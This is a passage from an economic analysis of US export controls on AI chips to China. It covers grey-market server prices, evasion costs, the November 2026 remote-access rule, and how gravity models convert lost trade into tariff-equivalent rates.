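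Rental prices show how much scarcer the chips have become. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) gives figures from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that tracks more than 200 data-centre companies. Its index put the rent for one B300 at 4.55 dollars an hour in November 2025 and 7.19 dollars on 24 November 2026, an increase of 58 percent. If the price of a US server had risen by as much since late 2025, it would have reached about 790,000 dollars, and the November price gap would be 280 to 330 percent instead of 400 to 580. This estimate is rough because server prices needn't rise by the same proportion as rents, but it shows that a large part of the apparent gap could come from a US price that doesn't clear the market. A better reference would be the US resale price of a B300 server available for immediate delivery, because the Shenzhen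 spot quotes are also for immediate delivery.

The same hardware cost over 80 percent more to buy in China than in the United States, but apparently no more to rent. The Chinese rent of 190,000 yuan a month in April works out at about 4.65 dollars per chip-hour if it covers eight chips running around the clock. Liquid Compute's index was 4.55 dollars five months earlier and 7.72 dollars six months later, having risen steadily for most of that time. Some of the companies renting out servers in China may have bought them before prices rose, or the servers may have been outside the mainland. The controls cost a company that could rent at that price far less than the gap in server prices implies.

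### Evasion cost, margin and scarcity rent

The price gap combines the cost of evading the ban with a scarcity rent, which exists only because few servers get through. The low prices of late 2025 are the most useful evidence for separating the two. A server that cost 3.5 million yuan in the United States then sold for about 4 million in China. The difference of half a million, or 14 percent of the US price, had to cover smugglers' expenses and legal risk, dealers' profits and any tax. If the 4 million included value-added tax, almost nothing was left for the rest. Evasion was therefore cheap at the time, and smugglers could apparently bring in enough B300s to keep scarcity rents low.

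Carrying the servers across the border probably remained cheap. Zhang Yilin, another middleman in the Caijing article, says he brought two B300 servers from Japan in March and April and expected to earn about 10,000 yuan on each, because he didn't know what they were worth. Zhou hoped for a fee of 5,000 dollars in cryptocurrency per server, about 0.2 percent of the October price, so ten such middlemen would add only about 2 percent.

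The servers cost more to obtain in the first place. On 24 August prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, announced charges against nine people over exports of B300 servers. According to their statement, as reported by Caijing, a buyer has to pass Nvidia's vetting and declare how it will use the machines, and the manufacturer inspects the site for orders of eight or more. The prosecutors allege that the defendants used one company to pose as the final customer, a second to provide the money and a third in Japan to ship the servers onward, with help from managers at the Taiwanese offices of Nvidia and Supermicro. All of these participants need to be paid, and they will want more as prosecutions become more likely. Industry sources told Reuters that supply dried up after US authorities charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, in March 2026.

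The September prices allow a rough breakdown, assuming that the spot quote of 15 million yuan included value-added tax, as the contract of 8 September did, and that whoever offered that contract expected to cover their costs.

| Part of the price | Million yuan | Percent of the US price |
|---|---|---|
| US price of the server | 3.7 | 100 |
| Evasion cost, sellers' legal risk and dealers' margin, with any rent in the contract price | 5.4 | 147 |
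| Extra for immediate delivery | 4.2 | 113 |
| Value-added tax | 1.7 | 47 |
| Total | 15.0 | 407 |

The 5.4 million yuan is an upper limit on what sellers expected evasion to cost, since a seller who intends to deliver wouldn't sign a contract at a loss. The true cost may be far lower, because less than a year earlier half a million yuan had to cover everything. The premium for immediate delivery is mostly scarcity rent, but buyers pay some of it for the lower risk of default, since they can inspect the server before paying. On these figures, scarcity accounts for at least a large minority of the price gap, but the available prices don't allow a more precise split between scarcity and evasion costs.

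Demand had certainly grown enough to create such rents. The Standard reported that Morgan Stanley found use of models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba had risen as much as six- or sevenfold between December 2025 and the following February and March. The supply of legal alternatives was not growing. Reuters' sources partly blamed the rise in B300 prices on the dispute between Washington and Beijing over the H200, which kept that chip out of China. The shortage also affected chips that Nvidia launched in 2020. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as 82,000 dollars after the crackdown and a customs freeze. The US ban on the B300 therefore explains only part of its price gap, because Beijing's block on the H200 also sends buyers to the grey market.

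Quoted prices don't include the legal risk that buyers bear. Many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books for fear of US sanctions, according to the same Reuters report. That fear reduces what they are willing to pay a smuggler, so the export control can lower the grey-market price while making these companies worse off.

### Prices around the November 2026 rule

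Economists can use an event study to estimate how the remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November changed prices. They compare prices shortly before and after that date and attribute the difference to the rule, provided that nothing else important happened in between.

In theory, the rule should have raised prices in China and lowered them elsewhere. At 7.19 dollars an hour per chip, a company could rent eight B300s for a year for about 504,000 dollars. Shenzhen dealers wanted 3 million dollars for a server, enough to pay for almost six years of rental. A Chinese company that could rent abroad at that price had little reason to buy from smugglers, but the rule threatened to stop large users from doing so. Data centres outside China would also lose some of their best customers. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, describes Chinese companies as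 the dominant tenants in South-East Asia's rental market for computing power.

Prices moved in these directions. The asking price in Shenzhen rose from 2.8 million dollars in early November to between 3 and 3.4 million on 25 November, while Liquid Compute's rental index fell 7 percent from 7.72 dollars at the end of October. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, told The Business Times that data centres in the Asia-Pacific that had counted on Chinese customers were trying to find American ones. Jack Duhamel, who runs the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, linked the sudden offers of thousands of B300s directly to the rule, and one seller had told the company the same, according to Stan.

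But prices in Shenzhen were already rising. Between 10 October and early November they went from about $2.53 million to $2.8 million, an increase of roughly 10 percent in a month. At that pace they would have reached about $2.95 million by 25 November without any new rule. The Washington Post's quotes are only 2 to 15 percent higher than that, and its reporter could simply have spoken to different dealers. Jain says rents began to fall in October, weeks before the announcement.

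Other events also blur the comparison. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that Washington was considering limits on remote access by the end of August, so dealers and data centres had more than two months to prepare. According to Downing, by 9 November Nvidia was already requiring partners that rent out its chips to keep 51 percent of the business non-Chinese. After the rule, Nvidia told partners in South-East Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). The suspension went beyond a licence requirement and may have made smuggling through the region harder. The price changes are best read as the combined effect of several restrictions introduced over a few months, of which the rule was the most formal.

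The price gap can widen partly because prices fall outside China. As a rough example, suppose the price of a server rose from 2.8 to 3.2 million dollars in China and fell by 7 percent elsewhere, in line with rents, from 550,000 to about 511,500 dollars. The gap would widen from 409 to 526 percent. Of that 117-percentage-point increase, 73 points would come from the higher price in China and 44 from the lower price elsewhere. The lower price elsewhere is a loss to data-centre owners in Malaysia or Singapore and a gain to their new American customers. An analyst who wants to know how much the rule hurt Chinese companies should therefore hold the reference price at its level before the rule.

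The effect on Chinese prices may not last. A B300 server in Malaysia that loses its Chinese tenant would sell for several times as much in Shenzhen as in the United States. That gives smugglers a strong incentive to move some of these servers to China, and if they succeed, the extra supply will push the price there back down.

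## How a gravity model turns lost trade into a tariff rate

Grey-market prices cover only the servers that reach China. To measure how much trade the controls removed, economists have to estimate what the United States would have exported without the controls. They usually do this with a gravity model, a statistical model that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the costs of trading.

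### Size, costs and access to other partners

The gravity model is named by analogy with physics because trade between two countries grows with their size and shrinks with the distance between them. Early gravity equations had little theory behind them. Anderson and van Wincoop (2003), in *Gravity with Gravitas*, derived a version from consumer demand that is now standard. They assumed that each country produces its own kind of good and that buyers everywhere have the same tastes.

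If trade cost nothing, buyers in every country would divide their spending in the same way. A seller country with 20 percent of world income would receive 20 percent of every other country's spending, so a country with an income of $1,000 would spend $200 on the seller's goods.

Trade costs reduce this amount by a factor that depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods from different countries when relative prices change. If a trade cost multiplies the price by t, spending on the good falls to t^−(σ − 1) times its former level, other things equal. With σ at 5, a trade cost of 10 percent cuts spending to 1.1^−4, or 68 percent, of its former level, so the 200 dollars fall to 137.

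Other things are rarely equal, because buyers compare each seller with the alternatives. Anderson and van Wincoop therefore added a term for each country that they called multilateral resistance, an average of the barriers between that country and all its trading partners. The full equation is:

trade = (seller's income × buyer's income ÷ world income) × [t ÷ (seller's resistance × buyer's resistance)]^−(σ − 1)

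A country with high resistance trades more with any given partner, because its other options are worse. If Taiwan and South Korea stopped selling chips to China, for example, Chinese companies would buy more American chips at any given cost.

The effect can be very large for small countries. Anderson and van Wincoop imagine a country with two regions and another with 100, all equally rich, where every region sells one unit to each region, including itself. A new barrier then cuts trade between the two countries by 20 percent. Each region in the small country exports 20 fewer units, so it sells ten more to itself and ten more to its neighbour. Trade between the two neighbours rises from one unit to 11, although the barriers between them have not changed. In the large country, trade between regions rises by only 0.4 percent.

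In 1995 John McCallum found that Canadian provinces traded 22 times as much with one another as with US states, after allowing for size and distance. This suggested that the border was an enormous barrier to trade, even though it was open. Anderson and van Wincoop showed that much of the ratio came from the small size of Canada's economy. They estimated that borders reduced trade between the United States and Canada by 44 percent.

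### Isolating the effect of a control

Researchers can't observe multilateral resistance directly, so most replace it with fixed effects. These are separate constants that the model estimates for each country, product or month, or for combinations of them. A fixed effect absorbs everything the observations in its group have in common, including factors the researcher hasn't identified.

Bonnet and colleagues use three sets of fixed effects for US exports. A constant for each destination and product absorbs lasting differences, such as long-standing relationships between suppliers and customers. A constant for each product and month absorbs worldwide changes in the supply of that product, such as when a new factory opens. A constant for each destination and month absorbs changes that affect everything a country buys, such as a recession. The remaining changes are specific to one product in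 one destination at one time, such as the effect of an export control.

This comparison across products, destinations and time is called a triple difference. The following numbers are invented to show how it works.

| US exports, million dollars | Before the control | After the control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted chips to China | 100 | 54 | −46% |
| Targeted chips to other countries | 200 | 240 | +20% |
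| Other chips to China | 50 | 45 | −10% |
| Other chips to other countries | 100 | 100 | 0% |

Outside China, exports of targeted chips grew by 20 percent while those of other chips stayed the same. China bought 10 percent less of the chips that the control didn't cover. Without the control, exports of targeted chips to China would therefore have been about 108 million dollars (100 × 1.2 × 0.9). They were 54 million, so the control halved them. Comparing exports to China before and after the control would have shown a fall of 46 percent, and comparing them only with exports to other destinations would have shown 55 percent.

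The result depends on the assumption that exports would have been 108 million dollars without the control. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and Chinese demand for AI chips, relative to other chips, may then have grown far more than demand elsewhere did. If such a boom would have raised exports to 216 million dollars, the control removed 75 percent of them, not 50. A fixed effect for each combination of destination, product and month would absorb the boom, but it would also absorb the effect of the control. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the control, but that check can't detect a boom that began at about the same time as the control.

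Redirected sales cause an error in the other direction, because counting them as normal growth overstates the loss. Suppose 20 million of the 240 million dollars of targeted chips went to other countries only because China was closed to them. Then true growth outside China was 10 percent, expected exports to China were 99 million dollars, and the control removed 45 percent of them.

### Why zeros matter

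Taking logarithms turns the gravity equation into a sum, which any statistics program can estimate. But zero has no logarithm, so this method drops every case in which a country bought nothing, and those are the cases where an export control worked best.

Suppose a control targets ten products, each with exports to China of $10 million a month, and ends sales of eight while leaving the other two unchanged. Total exports fall from $100 million to $20 million a month. A regression in logarithms still shows no effect, because it drops the eight zeros and compares the two remaining products only with their own past exports.

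Bonnet and colleagues prefer Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood (PPML), which works with trade in dollars and keeps the zeros. Its coefficients make predicted trade add up to actual trade within every group that has its own fixed effect. In the example, it estimates the full fall of 80 percent. The method is called "pseudo" because its estimates are valid even if trade doesn't follow a Poisson distribution, which normally describes counts. PPML also avoids a bias that João Santos Silva and Silvana Tenreyro identified in 2006, which affects regressions in logarithms when some trade flows are much more erratic than others.

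PPML still can't produce a finite estimate of the effect of a complete ban, because if exports of every targeted product fall to zero and stay there, a lower coefficient always fits the data better.

### From a coefficient to a tax rate

The regression produces a coefficient for the control, here called b, which is the natural logarithm of actual trade divided by expected trade. In the triple-difference example, b is the logarithm of 54 ÷ 108, or −0.69. The other ingredient is the trade elasticity, e. If the elasticity is constant, a tax at rate T reduces trade to (1 + T)^−e of its former level. Setting this equal to the control's effect gives the tariff equivalent:

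(1 + T)^−e = exp(b), so T = exp(−b ÷ e) − 1

With an elasticity of 5, the control that halved exports was equivalent to a tax of 15 percent.

Bonnet and colleagues use a common shortcut, dividing the percentage fall in trade by the elasticity. For the same control, this gives 50 ÷ 5, or 10 percent. The two formulas give similar results for small reductions in trade but differ more for larger ones.

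| Fall in exports | Exact rate, e = 5 | Shortcut, e = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6% | 4% |
| 50% | 15% | 10% |
| 90% | 58% | 18% |
| 99% | 151% | 19.8% |
| 100% | Infinite | 20% |

The shortcut makes little difference to the Joint Research Centre's own figures. For the 22 percent fall in the Centre's preferred estimate, it gives 4.3 percent, while the exact formula gives 5.0 percent. But it fails for anything close to a ban. Exports can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the shortcut can never give a rate above 1 ÷ e, which is 20 percent with an elasticity of 5. A chip that disappeared from the export records would get a rate of 20 percent even if smugglers were selling it at five times the US price.

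The shortcut effectively replaces the constant-elasticity demand curve with a straight line on which sales stop at a tax of 20 percent. Demand may well reach zero at some finite price, but the shortcut calculates that price from how buyers respond to small taxes, which doesn't show what the most eager buyer would pay.

The exact formula has the opposite weakness, because its results for a near-ban depend on tiny amounts of remaining trade. The rate is 151 percent if 1 percent of expected exports survive and 298 percent if 0.1 percent survive. A rate of 400 percent would require exports to fall to one part in 3,125 of the expected level. A few misclassified shipments could easily exceed that amount, so an estimate from customs data can't reliably be used to distinguish a 150 percent barrier from a 400 percent one.

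Both formulas must also be applied to the direct effect of the barrier, not the total change in trade. In Anderson and van Wincoop's results, the barrier at the US–Canadian border would by itself have reduced trade by about 80 percent. But borders also made every other foreign partner harder to reach, which raised multilateral resistance and offset much of the loss, leaving a total fall of 44 percent. They converted the direct effect, a coefficient of −1.58, into a tariff equivalent of 48 percent, assuming that σ was 5 and e therefore 4. Applying the same formula to the total fall would have given only 16 percent.

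This matters for AI chips because the United States is the dominant supplier. A control on American chips worsens China's access to such chips in general, which raises its multilateral resistance for that product. A triple difference on US exports alone can't separate this rise from the control's direct effect, so its coefficient understates the barrier. In the extreme case, Chinese companies would have no other source and a fixed budget. If a licensing cost raised the export price, they would spend the same sum on fewer chips, so the value of exports wouldn't change and the estimated tariff equivalent would be zero.

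### Which exponent to use

The gravity equation above has σ − 1 as its exponent, but some studies use σ. The exponent depends on whether the value of trade includes the cost of the barrier.

Suppose buyers purchase 100 chips at 100 dollars each, and a 10 percent tax raises the price to 110 dollars. With σ at 5, they now buy 62 chips. The sellers' revenue before tax falls 38 percent, from 10,000 to about 6,200 dollars, which corresponds to an exponent of 5. Because buyers pay more for each chip, their spending falls only 32 percent, to about 6,800 dollars, which corresponds to an exponent of 4.

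Anderson and van Wincoop use σ − 1 because they assume that exporters pay the trade costs and pass them on, so the recorded value of exports includes them. Cipollina and De Benedictis (2026), in *Leveraging US Commercial Adjustments*, use σ in their model of US imports, where the tariff is part of the price that buyers face. For an export control, the right choice depends on who pays. If Nvidia adds the cost of obtaining a licence to its invoice, the export records include that cost and the exponent is σ − 1. If a middleman in a third country adds the cost after the chips have left the United States, the records exclude it and the exponent is σ. (The formula for the cost of losing a whole variety of product also uses σ − 1.)

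With σ at 5, the tariff equivalent of a 90 percent fall in trade is 58 or 78 percent, depending on the choice. With σ at 2, it is 216 or 900 percent. Low values of σ are realistic. In *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*, Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023) estimated a long-run elasticity of about 2 for trade values that exclude the tariff, which implies about 1 for values that include it.

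Some trade models don't derive the trade elasticity from σ. In Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum's model, for example, it depends on how much productivity varies between producers. An analyst can avoid choosing between these models by taking the elasticity directly from tariff data, but still has to check that both sets of trade data treat the barrier's cost the same way.

### Where standard elasticities come from

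The elasticity, e, is the weakest part of the calculation because it usually comes from studies of other goods, whereas the coefficient b comes from data on chips. Bonnet and colleagues set e at 5, citing a 2015 study by Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro and a 2014 study by Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare. They also try 3 and 7.

Caliendo and Parro's method compares trade between countries that charge each other different tariffs at a given time. If countries trade much more where tariffs are low, the estimated elasticity is high. But a government may keep a tariff low because its country's buyers especially want a product from a particular partner. Sales that come from those buyers' tastes are then counted as an effect of the low tariff.

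Boehm and colleagues tested how the estimated trade elasticity changes with the factors a gravity regression accounts for, using trade between 183 economies in more than 5,000 product categories from 1995 to 2018. A conventional regression with fixed effects for importers and exporters gave an elasticity of 7.0. Adding distance, common borders, shared language and colonial ties reduced it to 2.1. Allowing for all lasting differences between each pair of countries in each product group reduced it to 1.0.

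Boehm and colleagues' preferred estimates also account for the possibility that governments change tariffs in response to trade. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must normally charge one another the same tariff, known as the most-favoured-nation rate, but can charge less to partners in a trade agreement. When a country changed its most-favoured-nation rate, Boehm and colleagues compared minor exporters that faced the change with exporters whose trade agreements shielded them from it. They chose minor exporters because they reasoned that the government was unlikely to have had them in mind when it changed the rate.

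The elasticity was 0.76 in the year after a tariff change, 1.24 after five years and 2.12 after ten. Exporters need time to find customers and build capacity, so a tax removes less trade at first than it eventually will. A control that halves exports within a year therefore corresponds to a much higher tax than one that takes a decade. Halving exports is equivalent to a tax of 149 percent at an elasticity of 0.76, 41 percent at 2 and 15 percent at 5.

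Published estimates for the chip controls combine a fall in trade over one or two years with an elasticity of 5, which is more than twice Boehm and colleagues' ten-year figure. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that elasticities grow over time, so their rates probably understate the long-run barrier. The understatement could be large. But the low elasticities are averages across many kinds of goods, and Boehm and colleagues' long-run estimates range from 0.75 to 5 across 11 broad product groups. However, according to Cipollina and De Benedictis, Tamberi (2026) studied changes in most-favoured-nation tariffs and found import elasticities considerably larger than the usual ones.

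### Why chips are harder still

Economists have few tariff changes from which to estimate an elasticity specifically for chips. Under the WTO's Information Technology Agreement of 1996, which China joined in 2003, members abolished their tariffs on semiconductors and computers, and most trade in chips has been tariff-free since then. The 25 percent US duty on H200s doesn't help much either, because Nvidia says it absorbed the cost and Beijing was limiting sales at the same time.

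Researchers can use differences in chip prices instead. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) does this with a survey by the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry body. The data contain 17,089 quarterly responses from 2004 to 2019. The responses come from "fabless" firms, which design chips but pay factories called foundries to make them, and record what the firms paid for wafers, the silicon discs on which foundries make many chips at once.

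High demand can raise prices, so a simple comparison of prices and quantities would mismeasure how buyers respond to price. Goldberg and colleagues therefore used price differences that came from foundries' production experience and local wages, which affect costs but should not affect what buyers want. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 16.5 between wafers of the same technology from different countries, and 7.0 between wafers of different technologies (different wafer sizes or circuit widths). Buyers therefore switched more readily between countries than between technologies.

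A supplier's market share determines which elasticity matters more. In the paper's model, a supplier with a very small share of the market for its technology faces an elasticity close to 16.5, because buyers have many equivalent alternatives. A supplier with a 90 percent share faces an elasticity of about 7.4, because most of its customers could only switch to another technology. The lower figure is the better guide to Nvidia's position in advanced AI chips, though neither may be a good one.

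There are good reasons to doubt that. The survey covers processors, systems on a chip and simple integrated circuits, but not memory, and it ends before the AI boom. More importantly, it measures how Nvidia and similar firms choose between foundries, not how a Chinese AI company chooses between Nvidia and Huawei. A company that replaces Nvidia's chips has to adapt its software, which makes switching harder than the wafer estimates suggest. Bonnet and colleagues also expect advanced chips with few substitutes to have an elasticity below 5.

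Even for wafers, the estimate across technologies is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.7 to 12.3. A 90 percent fall in trade would correspond to a tax of 287 percent at the lower end of that interval and 21 percent at the upper end.

The next table applies the exact formula to elasticities from 1 to 7 and also shows the highest rate the shortcut could give for any fall in trade.

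| Trade elasticity | Exact rate, 50% fall | Exact rate, 90% fall | Ceiling of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 900% | 100% |
| 2 | 41% | 216% | 50% |
| 3 | 26% | 115% | 33% |
| 4 | 19% | 78% | 25% |
| 5 | 15% | 58% | 20% |
| 6 | 12% | 47% | 17% |
| 7 | 10% | 39% | 14% |

The estimated tax varies most at low elasticities, because halving the elasticity squares the factor by which the tax multiplies the price. For a 90 percent fall in trade, that factor is 1.78 at an elasticity of 4 and 3.16 at an elasticity of 2. Bonnet and colleagues test values from 3 to 7, so they leave out the values below 3, where the choice matters most.

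A 90 percent fall in trade would imply a tariff equal to a 400 percent grey-market price gap if the elasticity were about 1.4. That is far below the standard value of 5, but it is between the averages that Boehm and colleagues found five and ten years after a tariff change.

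## Published estimates from semiconductor trade flows

Most gravity studies of the chip controls report only how much trade fell. Bonnet and colleagues also convert the fall into a tax, which gives the 4 to 7 percent figure. Researchers disagree about the size of the fall. With the same elasticity of 5, the published results imply anything from a small export subsidy to a tax of more than 20 percent.

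### The data behind the 4 to 7 percent

Bonnet and colleagues used monthly export records from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. They count Hong Kong and Macao as part of China. The records cover 32 six-digit product codes from the Harmonized System (HS), the international customs classification. Six digits is the most detailed level that all countries share. Seventeen of the codes are for equipment, 13 for chips and other finished components, and two for wafers and chemicals. None is for servers, so the study's figures cover different products from the grey-market quotes.

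The dates of the controls come from Global Trade Alert, a database of government measures that affect trade. A June 2020 rule on military uses covered one chip code, and the August 2022 restrictions on Nvidia's chips covered five. The broader rules of October 2022 and November 2023 each covered 11 chip codes and five equipment codes. The study leaves out measures against named companies such as Huawei, because they affect only part of China's trade in a product.

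From October 2022, this leaves 16 uncontrolled codes for comparison. Only two are for finished components, and twelve are equipment codes from a list that includes vacuum pumps, fans and filters. The triple difference therefore compares US chip exports to China largely with exports of machinery. If Chinese companies wanted fewer chips and more factory equipment for reasons unrelated to the controls, the estimated effect of the controls would include that shift. A similar shift occurred in 2023, when China's total chip imports fell and its equipment imports grew.

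Exports from other countries provide a partial check on whether Chinese demand for chips slumped. A slump should have reduced their sales too, but the study finds that their chip exports to China changed by only 0.2 percent on average. However, these exports were about 16 percent higher in the month when a control began and about 36 percent lower ten months later. Demand could therefore have been slumping while Chinese buyers temporarily replaced American chips with chips from these other countries.

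### The fall in US chip exports

Bonnet and colleagues estimate that the controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21.6 percent with PPML, their preferred method. Ordinary least squares (OLS) on the logarithm of exports gives a fall of 36.1 percent. Months without exports explain little of the difference, since they found no sign that such months became more common. Weighting probably explains more, because PPML gives the most weight to the largest trade flows, while OLS counts a product with small sales as much as one with large sales. The two results are compatible if exports of the typical product fell by more than a third but those of the biggest products fell less.

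The next table compares the published tax rates, which use the shortcut of dividing the fall by the elasticity, with the rates from the exact formula.

| Trade elasticity | PPML, published | PPML, exact | OLS, published | OLS, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 5.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| 7 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With the exact formula, the headline range of 4 to 7 percent becomes 5 to 9 percent. Statistical uncertainty matters more than the choice of formula. At an elasticity of 5, the 95 percent confidence interval for the tax is 0 to 10 percent with PPML and 2.5 to 17 percent with OLS. If the elasticity could be from 3 to 7, the intervals widen to 0 to 18 percent with PPML and 2 to 29 percent with OLS. With the elasticity of 0.76 that Boehm and colleagues found one year after a tariff change, the central estimates would be 38 percent with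 PPML and 80 percent with OLS.

The PPML estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. In a later summary, *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, the same researchers, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), write that US chip exports "declined significantly", without mentioning that the estimate missed this threshold. The fall is still probably real. When the researchers extended the comparison from 32 codes to all traded products, the estimated fall in exports was 26 percent with PPML and 29 percent with OLS, both significant at the 5 percent level. The corresponding taxes are 6 and 7 percent.

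It is less certain that the controls caused the whole 22 percent decline. In the paper's charts, US chip exports to China begin to fall in the second half of 2021, about a year before the main controls, while exports to the rest of the world stay fairly stable. EU chip exports to China also fell, though by less. Researchers usually check for earlier trends by estimating a separate effect for each month before and after a control. Bonnet and colleagues do this for the other exporters but not for the United States. If US sales of the controlled chips were already shrinking relative to the comparison products, the 22 percent includes some of that earlier decline.

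Rerouting could also make the fall look larger than it was. If exporters had sent chips to South-East Asia for resale in China, the records would show lower exports to China and higher exports to the region. The study found no significant change in US chip exports to the ten countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). This check, which the study describes as preliminary, can't detect chips that went to the region from Taiwan.

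They also caution that the conversion holds all other prices and trade flows constant, and that the equivalent tax rates for advanced and older chips probably differ a lot. For example, if the banned chips had made up 22 percent of the trade and the rest had continued to sell at the same prices and volumes, exports would have fallen by 22 percent without any buyer facing a 5 percent barrier.

### Equipment from other countries

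The study's clearest result is that other exporters sold China 66 percent more of the controlled types of chipmaking equipment than the model would otherwise predict, an increase of about $11.45 billion on the annual average before the controls. This PPML estimate falls to 37 percent in a stricter version of the model that allows for changes in Chinese demand for broader product groups. The OLS estimate is 23 percent. US equipment exports to China didn't change significantly.

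Bonnet and colleagues describe the increase as an implicit export subsidy. In their table, they estimate it at 4.5 to 13.2 percent with an elasticity of 5. The text below the table gives 13 to 28 percent, but the calculations support the lower range. The exact formula gives 4 to 10 percent, because the shortcut used for the table overstates subsidies and understates taxes.

"Subsidy" is a questionable description. Exports rose by 139 percent from the European Union, 94 percent from Singapore and 65 percent from Japan, but the large increase appeared only about eight months after a control began. The paper attributes it partly to Chinese companies buying ahead of restrictions they expected from the Dutch and Japanese governments. A subsidy raises sales by lowering the price, but these buyers were in a hurry and may well have paid more.

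Taiwan is the exception. Its exports to China fell by 38 percent for equipment and 25.8 percent for chips. The fall in chip exports is equivalent to a tax of about 6 percent, slightly more than the 5 percent for the United States. The paper's explanation for these declines is Taiwan's close ties to the American industry, since TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia and other US companies design. US export controls also apply to many of these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology.

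For comparison, most major suppliers joined the controls on chip exports to Russia. Under the same model, other countries' chip exports to Russia fell by an estimated 93 percent, equivalent to a 70 percent tax at an elasticity of 5. Bonnet and colleagues warn that Western sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine may account for much of this fall, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of US chip controls. Still, the large estimate for Russia suggests that the method alone doesn't explain the low figure for China.

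### A larger fall in processors

Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, found a much larger fall for the chips closest to those the controls target. The study, from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, uses monthly records from January 2018 to September 2023 for 36 exporting countries, 190 importing countries and 672 types of machinery and electrical goods. It estimates separate effects for four kinds of integrated circuit: processors, memory, amplifiers and a residual category.

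After the October 2022 rules, US processor exports to China were 56 percent lower in quantity and 64 percent lower in value than the model would otherwise predict. Prices didn't change significantly, which Hayakawa takes as a sign that American companies sold fewer of the same products instead of switching to cheaper ones.

Hayakawa doesn't convert these falls into tax equivalents. With the exact formula and an elasticity of 5, the fall in quantity is equivalent to a tax of 18 percent (confidence interval 11 to 26 percent), and the fall in value to a tax of 23 percent (15 to 31 percent). Both central estimates are well above the Joint Research Centre's 4 to 7 percent, although they come from the same kind of model and use the same elasticity.

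The choice between value and quantity can matter much more when the product mix changes. After the invasion of Ukraine, US processor exports to Russia fell by 78 percent in value but by almost 99 percent in quantity. The two figures differ because the average price rose about fifteenfold. The fall in value is equivalent to a tax of 35 percent, and the fall in quantity to a tax of 133 percent.

Hayakawa's study includes many exporters, so it can compare American processor exports to China with other countries' processor exports to China in the same month. This controls for changes in China's overall demand for processors, which Bonnet and colleagues couldn't do in their US regression because it contains only one exporter. But if Chinese companies replace American processors with ones from other countries, those countries' exports rise as American exports fall. The comparison counts both changes,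 so the model overstates the American loss.

The controls may not explain the whole fall in processor exports, because the value of US exports to China also fell by 35 percent for memory, 34 percent for amplifiers and 30 percent for the residual category. Amplifiers are analogue chips with little direct connection to AI computing, so the rules on advanced processors are unlikely to have caused their decline. Chinese buyers may have been turning away from American suppliers in general. If the fall in amplifiers represents that wider trend, the controls reduced processor exports by about 46 percent, equivalent to a tax of 13 percent.

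The timing also suggests that 64 percent is too high for the October 2022 rules alone. Hayakawa estimated a separate effect for each month and found that processor quantities had been much larger in 2019 and 2020. Exports fell mainly because of lower quantities when compared with the whole earlier period, but mainly because of lower prices when compared with September 2022, the month before the rules. Much of the fall in quantities may therefore have come before October 2022. The restrictions on Huawei and the letters that Nvidia received in August 2022 may have contributed to that earlier decline, but so may the end of the pandemic boom in electronics.

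For equipment, Hayakawa reports a 63 percent fall in the value of US exports to China, while Bonnet and colleagues find no significant change. One reason may be that Hayakawa looks at a single code for chipmaking machines. Stockpiling may also have made the fall look larger by raising exports above their normal level beforehand. After the United States blacklisted the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in December 2020, the quantity of American equipment going to China rose by 88 percent at lower average prices, perhaps because customers were preparing for further restrictions.

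### Effects on exporters outside the United States

The effects on third countries were mixed. Hayakawa found that Korean memory exports to China fell by 39 percent after the United States tightened the foreign direct product rule in 2020, and by another 31 percent after October 2022. The value of Taiwan's exports in the residual category, its main type of chip, didn't change significantly, and neither did the value of Japanese equipment exports.

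The estimates for the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, depend on how the model treats last-minute buying. Hayakawa initially found no significant effect of the October 2022 rules on Dutch equipment exports. After the study accounted separately for the rush to buy before Dutch controls began in September 2023, the rules appeared to have cut exports by 61 percent. From April 2023 the rush more than offset this cut, and exports were about 49 percent higher than before October 2022. This may explain why Bonnet and colleagues, whose data cover the whole rush, found such a large increase for the European Union.

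Hayakawa examined Taiwanese exports to China under code 847330, which the study uses for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. After the August 2022 restrictions, the value of these exports rose by 26 percent and their quantity by 40 percent. Hayakawa attributes the increase to shipments of Nvidia's slower but still legal A800 and H800, which met growing demand for AI. The conversion formula would turn the increase in value into an export subsidy of 4.5 percent, even though Chinese companies had lost access to the best chips and were buying large numbers of the next best.

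*The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* (Kim and Cho, 2024) studies South Korea in more detail, using monthly data to March 2024 and the country's own ten-digit product codes. After October 2022, South Korea's exports of controlled semiconductors to China fell by 13.7 percent overall, and its memory exports fell by 31.9 percent. At an elasticity of 5, these declines are equivalent to taxes of 3 and 8 percent.

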